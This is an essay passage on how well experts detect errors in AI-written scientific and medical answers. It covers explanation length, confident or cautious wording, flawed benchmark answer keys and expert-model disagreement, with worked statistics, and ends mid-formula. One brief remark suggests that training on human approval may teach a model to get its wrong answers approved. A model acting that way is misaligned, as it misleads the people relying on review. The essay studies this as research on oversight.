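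The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones. If declining to act counts as rejection, their detection rate was 43% and their false alarm rate 23%. If 20% of abstracts were false, about 16% of those that a reader with these rates accepted would still be false. The trial is small, and its results are only just consistent with the physicians being unable to tell false abstracts from accurate ones. Declining to act also isn't quite the same as spotting an error, because some physicians may have believed an abstract but considered the finding irrelevant to their patients.

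GPT-5 wrote both the true and the false abstracts, and the physicians rated the two kinds almost identically for structure and grammar. The quality of the writing therefore did not help them recognise the false ones. Yesil blames the polished prose for the physicians' errors but describes no comparison with plainer versions, so the results do not show that worse writing would have made them more careful.

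The physicians did give higher marks for structure, precision and accuracy to the abstracts they would act on. Good structure may have persuaded them, or they may have marked an abstract more generously because they already believed it. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect when they showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, although they had been told to judge the facts separately. Their poor impression of its relevance seems to have affected their judgment of its accuracy.

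A rough comparison with BrainBench also gives little reason to think that AI prose makes false abstracts harder to recognise. The value of d, a measure of how well readers separate true from false abstracts, was about 0.48 for BrainBench participants and about 0.57 for the emergency physicians. Neuroscientists wrote the false abstracts in BrainBench, yet readers found them about as hard to recognise as the physicians found GPT-5's. The tasks differ and the physicians' figure rests on only 80 judgments, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Both results may also reflect how little an abstract gives a reader to check.

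### Does expressed uncertainty make readers check more?

If an assured tone discourages objections, a cautious one might encourage them. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues reported factual errors more often in cautious answers (7.1%) than in answers with no instruction about tone (4.3%), although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. The published rates don't show whether the additional reports were about answers that were actually wrong. The crowdworkers may have checked cautious answers more carefully, or they may have treated doubt in the wording as a sign of error.

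General warnings that a model can be wrong may have less effect. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received diagnostic feedback attributed to ChatGPT. Standard warnings did not meaningfully change the students' diagnoses. The students already gave the feedback less weight than people typically give advice in such experiments, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that warnings have little effect once trust is below some level. Readers who trust a model more might respond differently, but the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* reacted inconsistently to a much stronger warning.

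Expressions of doubt can help readers decide which answers to check only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in correct ones, so a warning attached to every answer doesn't help. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and it expresses doubt in 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. The doubt then works like the first chemist's review in the earlier example, and only 10% of the answers without expressed doubt are wrong.

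Readers may check the confident answers less, but they could miss many more errors before losing the benefit. If they still rejected 10% of the correct answers, the share of the remaining errors they caught would have to fall from 60% to 10% before the confident answers they approved were wrong as often as the answers they approved when the AI never expressed doubt.

The result is different if the model expresses doubt equally often in right and wrong answers, because the confident answers are then still wrong 20% of the time. If readers trust them more anyway, and catch only 40% of the errors instead of 60%, the share of errors among the confident answers they approve rises from 10% to about 14%.

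## Do longer answers and explanations help experts check, or only persuade them?

A chemist given only a predicted yield has to accept it or work it out herself. If the model also explains how it got the number, she can check the steps and may find a false one within a minute. But an explanation usually presents only the case for the answer, and a longer one takes more of her attention. In experiments with lay readers, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experts can do more with an explanation because they know enough to check it, but there is much less evidence about them.

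### Five claims or twenty

Suppose a biologist has time to check five claims and always recognises a false claim when she checks it. If an answer makes five claims and one is false, she will find the error. If it makes twenty claims, one of them false, and she picks five at random, she will find the error only 25% of the time. In general,

detection rate = c × k / n

where n is the number of claims in the answer, k is the number she can check (at most n), and c is the chance that she recognises a false claim when she checks it. With a more realistic c of 0.8, her detection rate is 80% for the short answer and 20% for the long one. If 20% of answers are wrong and she rejects 10% of the correct ones, the surviving error share is about 5% for short answers and 18% for long ones.

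Experts can choose which claims to check. If the biologist skips ten of the twenty claims because she recognizes them as textbook facts, and the error is among the other ten, her chance of checking the false claim doubles to 50%. But she will miss an error that looks like a textbook fact. In the acoustics example, a reader who skipped the expansion of "BVI" as routine would have skipped the false step.

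Extra length should hinder checking less in a derivation than in a list of facts, because the steps of a derivation depend on each other. A wrong sign in one line usually carries through to the result, so a single test of the result, such as a limiting case, can reveal an error in any line. In a description of a signalling pathway, each claim may be true or false regardless of the others, so a biologist has to look them up one by one.

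The example assumes that the long answer contains no more errors than the short one. If one claim in five is false in both, the long answer contains four errors, and the biologist would find at least one of them 72% of the time by checking five claims at random. She would therefore reject most of the long answers. But if she corrected the errors she found and used the rest of the answer, she would on average fix one error and leave three.

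### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same. They recruited 179 American adults online and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and a third saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

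The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence. The team also varied the wording, and more assertive versions made participants more confident at every length.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the Bayes factor was more than 100. These figures measure how strong the evidence for a difference is, not how large the difference is.

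The longer explanations did not make participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The team measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing gives 0.5. The data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was a real one.

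In an earlier experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. This is slightly below the BrainBench participants' 63.4%, which measures much the same thing. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers far better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information the models had.

If longer explanations make readers more confident without making them better judges, readers will reject fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones. Suppose a reader who is weak at telling the two apart rejects 37% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones when explanations are short, but 20% and 15% when they are long. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, the reader would approve 126 wrong answers with short explanations and 160 with long ones. The share of approved answers that are wrong would rise only from about 18%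 to 19%, because the reader would also approve more correct answers. The additional harm would come from acting on answers the reader would otherwise have rejected.

### Would an expert have used the explanations better?

One multiple-choice question in the experiment asked what two carts have in common immediately after one hits the other, which is stationary, and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. In one short version, its explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions". This is false, since momentum is conserved and velocity generally isn't. The carts have the same velocity because they are stuck together. A long version avoided this mistake and correctly added that the carts have different momenta and kinetic energies because their masses differ.

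A physicist would notice the false law in the short version, but only because it included an explanation. That explanation might also lead a hasty physicist to reject a correct answer. As the example shows, the long and short versions differed in content as well as length, because the models wrote each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone padded an explanation without changing its substance.

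The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check what they read. After seeing GPT-3.5's answer, they chose the right option 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments disagreed with a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Steyvers and colleagues interpret the result to mean that participants may have treated length as a sign of quality because they knew so little.

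Participants who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers. In the groups that saw GPT-3.5's answers, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for participants who considered themselves less knowledgeable. But the participants were members of the public who rated their knowledge by guessing how well they would do on a test, so the comparison is weak evidence about people with doctorates. Even the long explanations were much shorter than a typical answer to a research question, and Steyvers and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to long, open-ended answers.

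*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomised trial that tested the effect of length more directly, though not with AI answers. People with various roles at a conference rated reviews of ten papers. Each review had a short original version and a longer one with the same content. Steyvers and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that longer reviews seem more persuasive and informative even when they contain nothing new. Familiarity with research evidently doesn't stop padding from influencing people. However, extra words can sway a rating of a review's quality more easily than a decision about whether a reaction mechanism is right, because a rater may reasonably take length as a sign of effort.

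### Long answers with errors against short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether people prefer a long answer with planted errors to a short correct one. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that required no special expertise, then checked and edited the answers. Each answer was about 50 or 100 words long. Some were correct, some contained one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones, and others had spelling or grammar mistakes instead.

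The judges, 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts", saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but Wu and Aji did not select them for knowledge of the questions' subjects, so they were not domain experts in the sense used here.

Wu and Aji summarised the choices with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other:

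expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The table uses this formula to convert their published ratings into the share of comparisons a long answer would win against a short correct one, counting a tie as half a win.

| The long answer contains | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67% | 68% |
| One minor factual error | 65% | 65% |
| Several minor factual errors | 59% | 49% |
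| Several major factual errors | 58% | 31% |

The crowdworkers preferred the long answer even when it contained several major errors. Many of these errors needed no expertise to spot. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The experts preferred the short correct answer to one with major errors, but they still tended to choose a long answer with one minor error. They made only 200 comparisons, and some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28, so differences of about ten points in their results could easily be due to chance.

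A judge who chooses a long answer with an error may have noticed the error and still found the answer more useful. Wu and Aji therefore asked judges to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, the experts' ratings imply that a long error-free answer would beat a short error-free one 69% of the time. The experts may have counted extra correct detail as greater accuracy, or length may have influenced their view of whether the answer was true.

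Wu and Aji also used the language models GPT-4 and Claude-1 as judges. Both favoured long answers, and GPT-4 had a stronger length bias than the human judges. It sometimes preferred a long answer even after finding errors in it. These models are now several generations old, and their choices aren't evidence about human reviewers.

More recent votes on scientific answers do not show a preference for length. On *SciArena* (2025), users compare two AI answers to a question about the scientific literature and vote for the better one. The developers put all the answers into a standard format, partly to reduce the influence of each model's style, and report reduced length bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalyses these votes and reports a length effect of −1.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People who ask about scientific literature may care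 less about length than crowdworkers do, or the standard format may have removed other features that usually come with long answers. The votes show which answers people preferred, but not whether longer answers hid more errors.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

An explanation can be convincing without helping a reader check the answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called error verifiability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Calculating it requires two verdicts on each answer, one based on only the question and final answer, and one based on the explanation as well. The verdict without the explanation sorts the answers into four groups.

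| | Right verdict without the explanation | Wrong verdict without the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | with the explanation, the rater should still reject it | with the explanation, the rater should now reject it |
| The answer is correct | with the explanation, the rater should still accept it | with the explanation, the rater should now accept it |

Within each group, Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation. Their score is the average of the four shares:

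v_bal = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4

Giving the groups equal weight prevents a rater from earning a high score through blind trust. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer will also be right 90% of the time. But this rater judges every answer correctly in the two groups of correct answers and none in the other two, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

### Students judging mathematics with and without the working

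Zhu and colleagues also ran a human study, in which 19 undergraduates judged answers to mathematics problems at the level of American school competitions. Half of the 40 answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers without working and eight others with the model's full working. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper, calculators or other tools.

The students' verdicts were right 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% of the time with it. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a slight decrease, but each figure rests on only about 150 judgments. The margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so the working may have raised accuracy by as much as six points or lowered it by as much as eleven. A large benefit seems unlikely, which is surprising because the team only chose students who had passed a test of judging AI solutions with the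 working shown and locating the errors in the wrong ones.

The students probably gained little because they could solve most of the problems themselves and compare results. The team also tested three small language models as raters, and the results fit this explanation. When the models had to give a verdict immediately, they were right 55.0% of the time without the working and 84.8% with it. When they could reason first, they reached 85.0% without the working, so reading it helped them about as much as attempting the problem.

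If the same applies to scientists, an explanation should be most helpful to readers who can follow a solution but wouldn't have worked it out alone. A physicist who has already calculated the result needs the explanation only to find where the model went wrong. Someone who can't follow the steps can judge only how convincing they sound, as many of Steyvers's participants probably did.

### Calculations and facts

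The v_bal scores in *Justified or Just Convincing?* come from model raters, so they are only a rough guide to how human readers would respond. They suggest that explanations are more useful for checking calculations than for checking facts. When raters saw the explanations, they rejected many of the wrong answers from three small models that they had accepted without them: 42–68% on two sets of mathematics problems, and 29–48% on two sets of mainly factual questions.

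Zhu and colleagues suggest that readers can check a calculation by comparing its steps with each other, but have to confirm each factual claim separately. Most scientific answers contain both. An answer about a reaction rate, for example, might combine an equation a chemist can check on paper with a measured constant she has to look up.

The team also tested length directly by having each model write five responses and picking the longest or the shortest. On competition mathematics, the longest responses scored 0.001 to 0.043 higher than random ones for all three models. On harder academic questions from many subjects, the shortest scored 0.010 to 0.037 higher. We would expect this pattern if length does less harm in calculations, but the differences are small and a single model gave all the verdicts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no rule for picking a response consistently improved verifiability.

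Better models did not produce explanations that were easier to check. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest v_bal scores, and the gap came mainly from wrong answers. Training one small model on people's preferences between responses also made raters less likely to reject its wrong answers after reading the explanation. On school arithmetic, they rejected 60% of the wrong answers that had initially been accepted, down from 72% before the training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this training makes the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removes clues to the error. Alternatively, a better model may fail only on harder problems, where any explanation would be harder to check. Sorting answers by the verdict given without the explanation corrects for some of this difference in difficulty, but probably not all.

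### Length reveals which answer came from the chatbot

Length also complicates studies that compare AI answers with human ones. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians at a drug information centre in Hannover, which advises other doctors on medicines. They collected 70 real queries from 2023, nearly all about individual patients. For each query, three doctors on the team saw the centre's answer and one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), unlabelled and in random order. The doctors had one, four and 23 years of professional experience, and the most experienced was a specialist in clinical pharmacology.

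The chatbot's answers had a median length of 186 words and the physicians' 77. The evaluators correctly identified the chatbot's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases, so the comparison was not effectively blind. About three quarters of the physicians' answers had fewer than 125 words, and about three quarters of the chatbot's had more than 122. Someone who saw a single answer and guessed "chatbot" whenever it exceeded about 123 words would therefore have been right roughly 75% of the time. To get almost every case right, the evaluators must also have used other clues, such as the style or the errors themselves.

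In Krichevsky and colleagues' study, evaluators preferred the physicians' answers to ChatGPT's longer ones in 97–100% of cases. They reported factual errors in 33–56% of ChatGPT's answers and 6–17% of the physicians'. The researchers acknowledge that recognising ChatGPT's answers may have led to confirmation bias. Some of the difference in reported errors may arise because evaluators searched those answers more closely.

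Most of it is probably real, because some of the chatbot's errors were gross. It described Actrapid, a form of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. The three physicians' errors that the team considered most serious were all omissions, such as failing to mention the risk of bleeding from a combination of two drugs. Longer answers leave less out but contain more statements that can be false, so evaluators will favour short answers if they look only for false statements and long ones if they look for gaps.

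The evaluators also differed in how many errors they found. The specialist reported errors in 39 of the chatbot's answers, the doctor with four years' experience in 23, and the doctor with one year's experience in 32, so the number didn't rise steadily with experience. If all 39 really contained errors, the doctor with four years' experience missed at least 16 of them and detected at most 59%. The three agreed almost perfectly on which answers were better, but their agreement on which answers contained errors was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49).

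An earlier study with a similar difference in length had the opposite result. According to Krichevsky and colleagues, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on an online forum with those of physicians. The median length was 211 words for ChatGPT and 52 for the physicians. Evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers higher for quality and empathy but did not assess factual accuracy. Length may have helped ChatGPT, but its answers may also have been better, since the questions were simpler and the physicians' replies very brief.

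Researchers could make such comparisons fairer by asking the model for answers as short as the physicians'. Evaluators would then have one less clue about who wrote each answer, and about the same amount of text to check. But a model limited to 77 words makes fewer claims and has fewer chances to be wrong, so its error rate may not apply to the longer answers people normally receive.

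## What is an expert's verdict worth when the model knows as much as the expert?

A chemist who knows the right answer can reject a wrong one, however long or well written it is. But a good model usually gets those questions right too, so as models improve, a larger share of their mistakes are on questions where the chemist is unsure herself. The value of her approval then depends on how much she knows, whether she notices when a question goes beyond her knowledge, and how much of a response she can check without knowing the right answer.

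### How far does a specialist's knowledge reach?

Specialists scored 65–74% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions described earlier, so they missed at least a quarter of the questions even in their own fields. Language models have reached the same level. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested several systems on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and their published figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got about 77–78% right. The comparison is only rough, because the specialists' scores may refer to a different subset and neither model is among the newest.

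*ChemExplain* allows a closer comparison, because chemists and a model answered the same questions. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an effect that chemists observed, and offers four explanations, each attributing the effect to a different part of the drawing. The answer counted as correct comes from the paper that reported the effect. The eight chemists averaged 73.3% on 600 questions, with individual scores from 68.3% to 80.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on the same 600.

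One of the chemists, a faculty member with over 15 years of experience in organic and medicinal chemistry, noted whether each question fell outside his main research area. He scored 94.1% on the 340 questions in his area and 42.3% on the 260 outside it. GPT-5.4 scored 70.6% and 84.6% on the same two sets. We can calculate from the published figures how often each was right when the other was wrong.

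| | In the chemist's area (340 questions) | Outside it (260 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 230 | 100 |
| Only the chemist right | 90 | 10 |
| Only GPT-5.4 right | 10 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 30 |

Of the 100 cases in the chemist's own area where only he or the model was right, the chemist was right in 90. Outside his area, the model was right in 120 of 130 such cases.

If he had reviewed GPT-5.4's answers in his area by rejecting every one that differed from his own, he would have rejected at least 90% of the wrong answers and only 4% of the correct ones. At most 4% of the answers he approved would have been wrong, compared with 29% before the review. Outside his area, the same method would have rejected 120 correct answers, or 55% of them. In the worst case, where he and the model always made the same mistake when both were wrong, 23% of the answers he approved would have been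 wrong, compared with 15% before the review. If they had picked their wrong options at random, the share would have been about 9%, but he would have rejected just as many correct answers.

These results come from one chemist, who decided for himself which questions were in his area. If he tended to mark questions as outside his area because he found them hard, the gap between his two scores is exaggerated. All counts in the table are multiples of ten, so some published figures may be rounded. The chemist answered without seeing the model's answers. If he had seen its wrong answers, he might have given up some of his correct ones, as the dermatology physicians did.

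### Who is right when an expert and a model disagree?

The pattern in the table is close to what a simple calculation predicts. Let k be the expert's error rate and e the model's, and assume that each is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the other is. When exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the model are

k(1−e) : e(1−k)

In the chemist's own area, k was 0.059 and e was 0.294, so the formula predicts the model would be right in 13% of these cases, and it was right in 10%. Outside his area, the formula predicts 88%, and the actual figure was 92%.

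When an expert and a model are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. As the model improves, the expert's objections become less likely to be right, even if her own accuracy stays the same. A chemist who is wrong on 6% of questions in her field would be right in about 87% of these disagreements with a model that is wrong on 29% of them. She would be right in half with a model that is also wrong on 6%, and in only about a quarter with one that is wrong on 2%.

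These odds apply when all anyone knows is that the two answers differ. If the chemist can point to a step that violates conservation of charge, her reason for rejecting the answer doesn't depend on how often she is right in general. Objections that others can check keep their value as models improve, but an expert's unexplained sense that an answer is wrong does not.

The calculation also assumes that the expert's errors and the model's are unrelated. In *ChemExplain*, they were modestly related. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 10% of the questions that all eight chemists got right, and on 42% of those that no more than four got right. Based on the chemists' votes, a typical chemist would have been right on about 69% of the questions GPT-5.4 got wrong, compared with 75% of the others. If this holds for later models, experts will still know the answers to many of the questions that models get wrong.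 But a better model could first stop making the mistakes that chemists easily recognise, and then it would not hold.

### Do experts know what they can judge?

An expert with gaps in her knowledge can still be a good reviewer if she knows where the gaps are. The best evidence on this comes from *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test in which participants read about an experiment's set-up and measurements and predict a result. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. One question describes a compact apparatus that cools rubidium atoms with lasers and sends them out in a continuous beam.

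Experts predicted experimental outcomes correctly about 20% of the time, while the 15 models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. Experts did worst in chemistry, at about 9%, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. Experts were correct about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest.

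This large difference suggests that scientists are quite good at telling when they know enough. But if they were right at least 5% of the time at every other rating, their overall average of 20% means that they gave the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

The models' ratings of their own predictions were almost useless, because the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Yet they did better on questions the experts considered predictable. An expert may therefore be able to judge how far to trust a model's prediction even when she couldn't have made it herself. If she thinks only an experiment can settle a question, a model's confident answer to it deserves little trust.

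The models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the finding about models' ratings may be out of date. Sehwag and colleagues say that they matched experts to questions by specialty, and about three quarters of the experts had a doctorate. But their list of experts' specialties by topic includes zoology under both particle physics and lasers. Some experts may have been given questions far from their field, which would lower the average of 20% and could also explain some of the questions they considered unpredictable.

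The experts also made their predictions without reading an argument for a particular result, so the test can't show how often a persuasive explanation might make an unpredictable outcome seem predictable.

### Errors in experts' answer keys

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found many mistakes in its expert-written answer key, though people usually assume that a model is wrong when its answer differs from a key.

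The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a test with questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions. The experts supplied an answer and a detailed solution with each question, and could win up to $5,000 for a question. The organisers gave each question to several leading language models and accepted it only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions, from more than 70,000 attempts, passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then assessed submissions in their own fields, and the organisers and reviewers approved the final set, of which 2,500 questions are public.

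FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching the scientific literature, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam using both human and AI review. It concluded that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Scale AI disputed the figure and, after its own check, put the error rate at 18%.

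*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a similar rate in physics. In a close review of 99 of the test's physics questions, 16 had a listed answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one question about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of loading cycles. The listed answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

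The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and listed the other 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Questions with a changed problem or answer appear to have made up about a quarter of the text-only questions, judging by the reported rise in models' scores on those questions and on the whole test.

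One of the corrected physics questions concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positively charged "hole" it leaves behind in a material. The original solution confused the binding energy with two other energies. This led to a negative Rydberg energy, a quantity that sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. The corrected solution gives a Rydberg energy R of 0.5 eV, with binding energies of 2 eV in the lowest state and 0.08 eV in the third. These values fit the usual formula for an idealised two-dimensional material:

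binding energy in state n = R / (n − ½)²

A physicist who knew the formula could have found the mistake in a minute or two, but the original reviewers missed it. The wrong answer came with a complete solution, as many wrong answers from models do. The reviewers were doing much the same job as someone who checks an AI answer. The audits suggest that very roughly 15–30% of answers written by experts are still wrong after a quick review by other experts.

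Much of this probably comes from how the organisers selected questions. They kept only questions that the models failed, and wrong answer keys are more common among those, as with the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*. About 19% of attempted questions got past the models. If 3% of attempted questions had a wrong key and all of these got through, they would make up 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. If 5% had a wrong key, they would make up 27%. The experts who wrote the questions may therefore have been right about 95% of the time, but the selection raised the share of errors, and the reviewers then failed to remove many of them.

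### How often is the model right and the key wrong?

On the questions where Zhai and colleagues corrected the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, and six other models gained between 30 and 40 points. On the full test, the corrections reduced the number of answers marked wrong by 11% to 15%, depending on the model.

Some apparent confident errors also disappeared. The team measured the gap between each model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, with 0 meaning a perfect match. For GPT-5.2, the gap on the changed questions fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from confident answers that the auditors later accepted. A scientist who relied on the original key would also have mistaken those answers for confident errors.

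These gains warrant caution. The auditors work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. The auditors also ran several leading models eight times on each question and used the results as evidence about whether the key was right, although experts made the final decisions. If the models' agreement influenced those decisions, the corrected key would move towards the models' answers, and their scores would rise even where the original key was right. Rewording an unclear question can also make it easier.

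*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, found two wrong keys in a similar way, both in an exam for high-school students. It rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model had matched the key. Other questions that nearly all the models missed were difficult, or depended on an image or on another question. A key is worth checking when several models agree on a different answer, but the models may all be wrong.

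An audit that starts from disagreements between the models and the answer key will miss an error in the key if the models make the same mistake as the key's author. This could happen with a widespread textbook error, which models could learn from the same books as the experts. Both the key and the models will then look more reliable than they are.

For 689 questions, more than a quarter of the test, the auditors couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid. The reasons included unresolved disagreements between experts and gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. About two thirds of the answers to physics questions that failed the first check remained uncertain. If teams of experts with time and several models to help them can't settle whether an answer is right, one scientist's approval of a model's answer to the same question is weak evidence that it's correct.

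### Are the remaining errors harder to see?

The specialist who commented on answers to a CritPt problem considered the best models' errors the most dangerous. The counts in *ChemExplain*'s error analysis support this impression. A chemistry faculty member read the reasoning behind three models' wrong answers to the 600 questions and sorted the answers by cause. Three other chemists repeated the sorting and agreed on 96.5% of the answers. Some of the counts below are calculated from published percentages.

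| What went wrong | ChemVLM | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the drawing | 100 | about 60 | 10 |
| The model lacked the relevant chemistry | 150 | about 90 | 30 |
| The model credited the wrong feature | 160 | 150 | 100 |
| All wrong answers | 410 | 300 | 140 |

GPT-5.4 made 90% fewer reading mistakes than ChemVLM, a small model specialised in chemistry, but only 38% fewer mistakes about which feature mattered most. In the second kind of mistake, the model describes the molecule correctly and uses plausible chemistry but picks the wrong cause. For example, one question asks why a rhenium–porphyrin complex is durable and responds efficiently to light. The three wrong options are its bromide ligand, its carbonyl ligands and its zinc-containing core. The complex contains all three, so a reader can't find the error by comparing the explanation with the drawing and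 has to know how much each part contributes.

The organic chemist's results also suggest that these errors are harder to catch. He correctly answered all 40 questions where GPT-5.4 had misread the drawing or lacked the chemistry, but only 60 of the 100 where it had credited the wrong feature. Most of the questions he missed were outside his area, so a specialist in the right area might have done much better. He also answered the questions without reading GPT-5.4's explanations, which might have misled him.

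Multiple-choice questions about causes make this kind of mistake more likely, because every option refers to something real. Other kinds of question may produce different errors. In a long calculation, for example, the remaining errors might be algebra slips, which a physicist can find by checking patiently.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. Qwen3-VL-8B got half of the 600 questions wrong, so if its mistakes had been unrelated to GPT-5.4's, it would have missed about 70 of the 140 questions that GPT-5.4 missed. It missed 100 of them. Agreement between two models should therefore reassure a reviewer less than it would if their mistakes were independent. These counts don't include how often both models chose the same wrong option, which is what would mislead her.

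Training may add to the problem, because a model that learns from human approval can become better at getting its wrong answers approved.

### A review that changes almost nothing

Suppose a model is wrong on only 5% of questions, and the remaining errors are so hard to see that the reviewer catches 20% of them. She also rejects 10% of the correct answers, like the first chemist in the earlier example. With p = 0.05, s = 0.20 and f = 0.10, the surviving error share is

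(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.040 / 0.895 ≈ 4.5%

Without any review it would have been 5%.

| | First chemist (p = 0.20, s = 0.60) | This reviewer (p = 0.05, s = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20% | 5% |
| Errors among approved answers | 10% | 4.5% |
| Errors caught per 1,000 answers | 120 | 10 |
| Correct answers rejected per 1,000 | 80 | 95 |

The error rate among approved answers fell by more than half, and nearly all of that improvement came from the model. Someone who looked only at those answers might wrongly conclude that the review was working better. The first chemist caught an error in about one of every eight answers she read, while this reviewer has to read 100 answers to catch one. At half an hour per answer, about what the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* needed, that would take her 50 hours. Fewer than one in ten of her rejections would be justified.

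The result depends heavily on how often she rejects correct answers. If she rejected 20% of them, her review would not reduce the share of errors. If she rejected 30%, 5.7% of the answers she approved would be wrong, a higher share than among the unreviewed answers.

Language models that check other models' answers can fail in this way. When Sedoc and colleagues used weaker pairs of models on Humanity's Last Exam, the answers the checker accepted were sometimes no more accurate than the ones it rejected, and sometimes less. They attribute this to checkers lacking the knowledge the questions require. No comparable experiment seems to have tested scientists, but the organic chemist's results outside his own area suggest that the same could happen to them.

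An average detection rate of 20% can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the quarter of the answers she knows best, and about 7% of the errors in the rest. If errors and false alarms are equally common in both parts, 2.3% of the answers she approves in the familiar quarter are wrong, and 5.2% of those she approves elsewhere. Her approval makes an answer more likely to be correct in the familiar quarter, but less likely outside it. If she can tell the two apart, as the experts in *SciPredict* apparently could with their own predictions, she would do better to give no verdict on the unfamiliar answers.

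The 20% is an assumption, and a specialist who stays in her own area might do far better. If the organic chemist's rates in his area also applied to a model that was wrong on 5% of questions, only about 0.5% of the answers he approved would be wrong. But his rates might not stay the same. The errors he caught came from a model that got 29% of the questions in his area wrong, and a model that got only 5% wrong might no longer make them.

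### Checking an answer you couldn't have produced

The strongest reason to expect more from expert review is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A physicist may be unable to solve a differential equation but can substitute a proposed solution and see whether it works. In such cases, a reviewer's verdict can be useful even when the model knows far more than she does.

Sedoc and colleagues draw on a branch of computer science that studies this advantage. In an interactive proof, a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier" by answering its questions. If a false claim survives each round of questions with probability at most q, it survives T independent rounds with probability at most

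q^T

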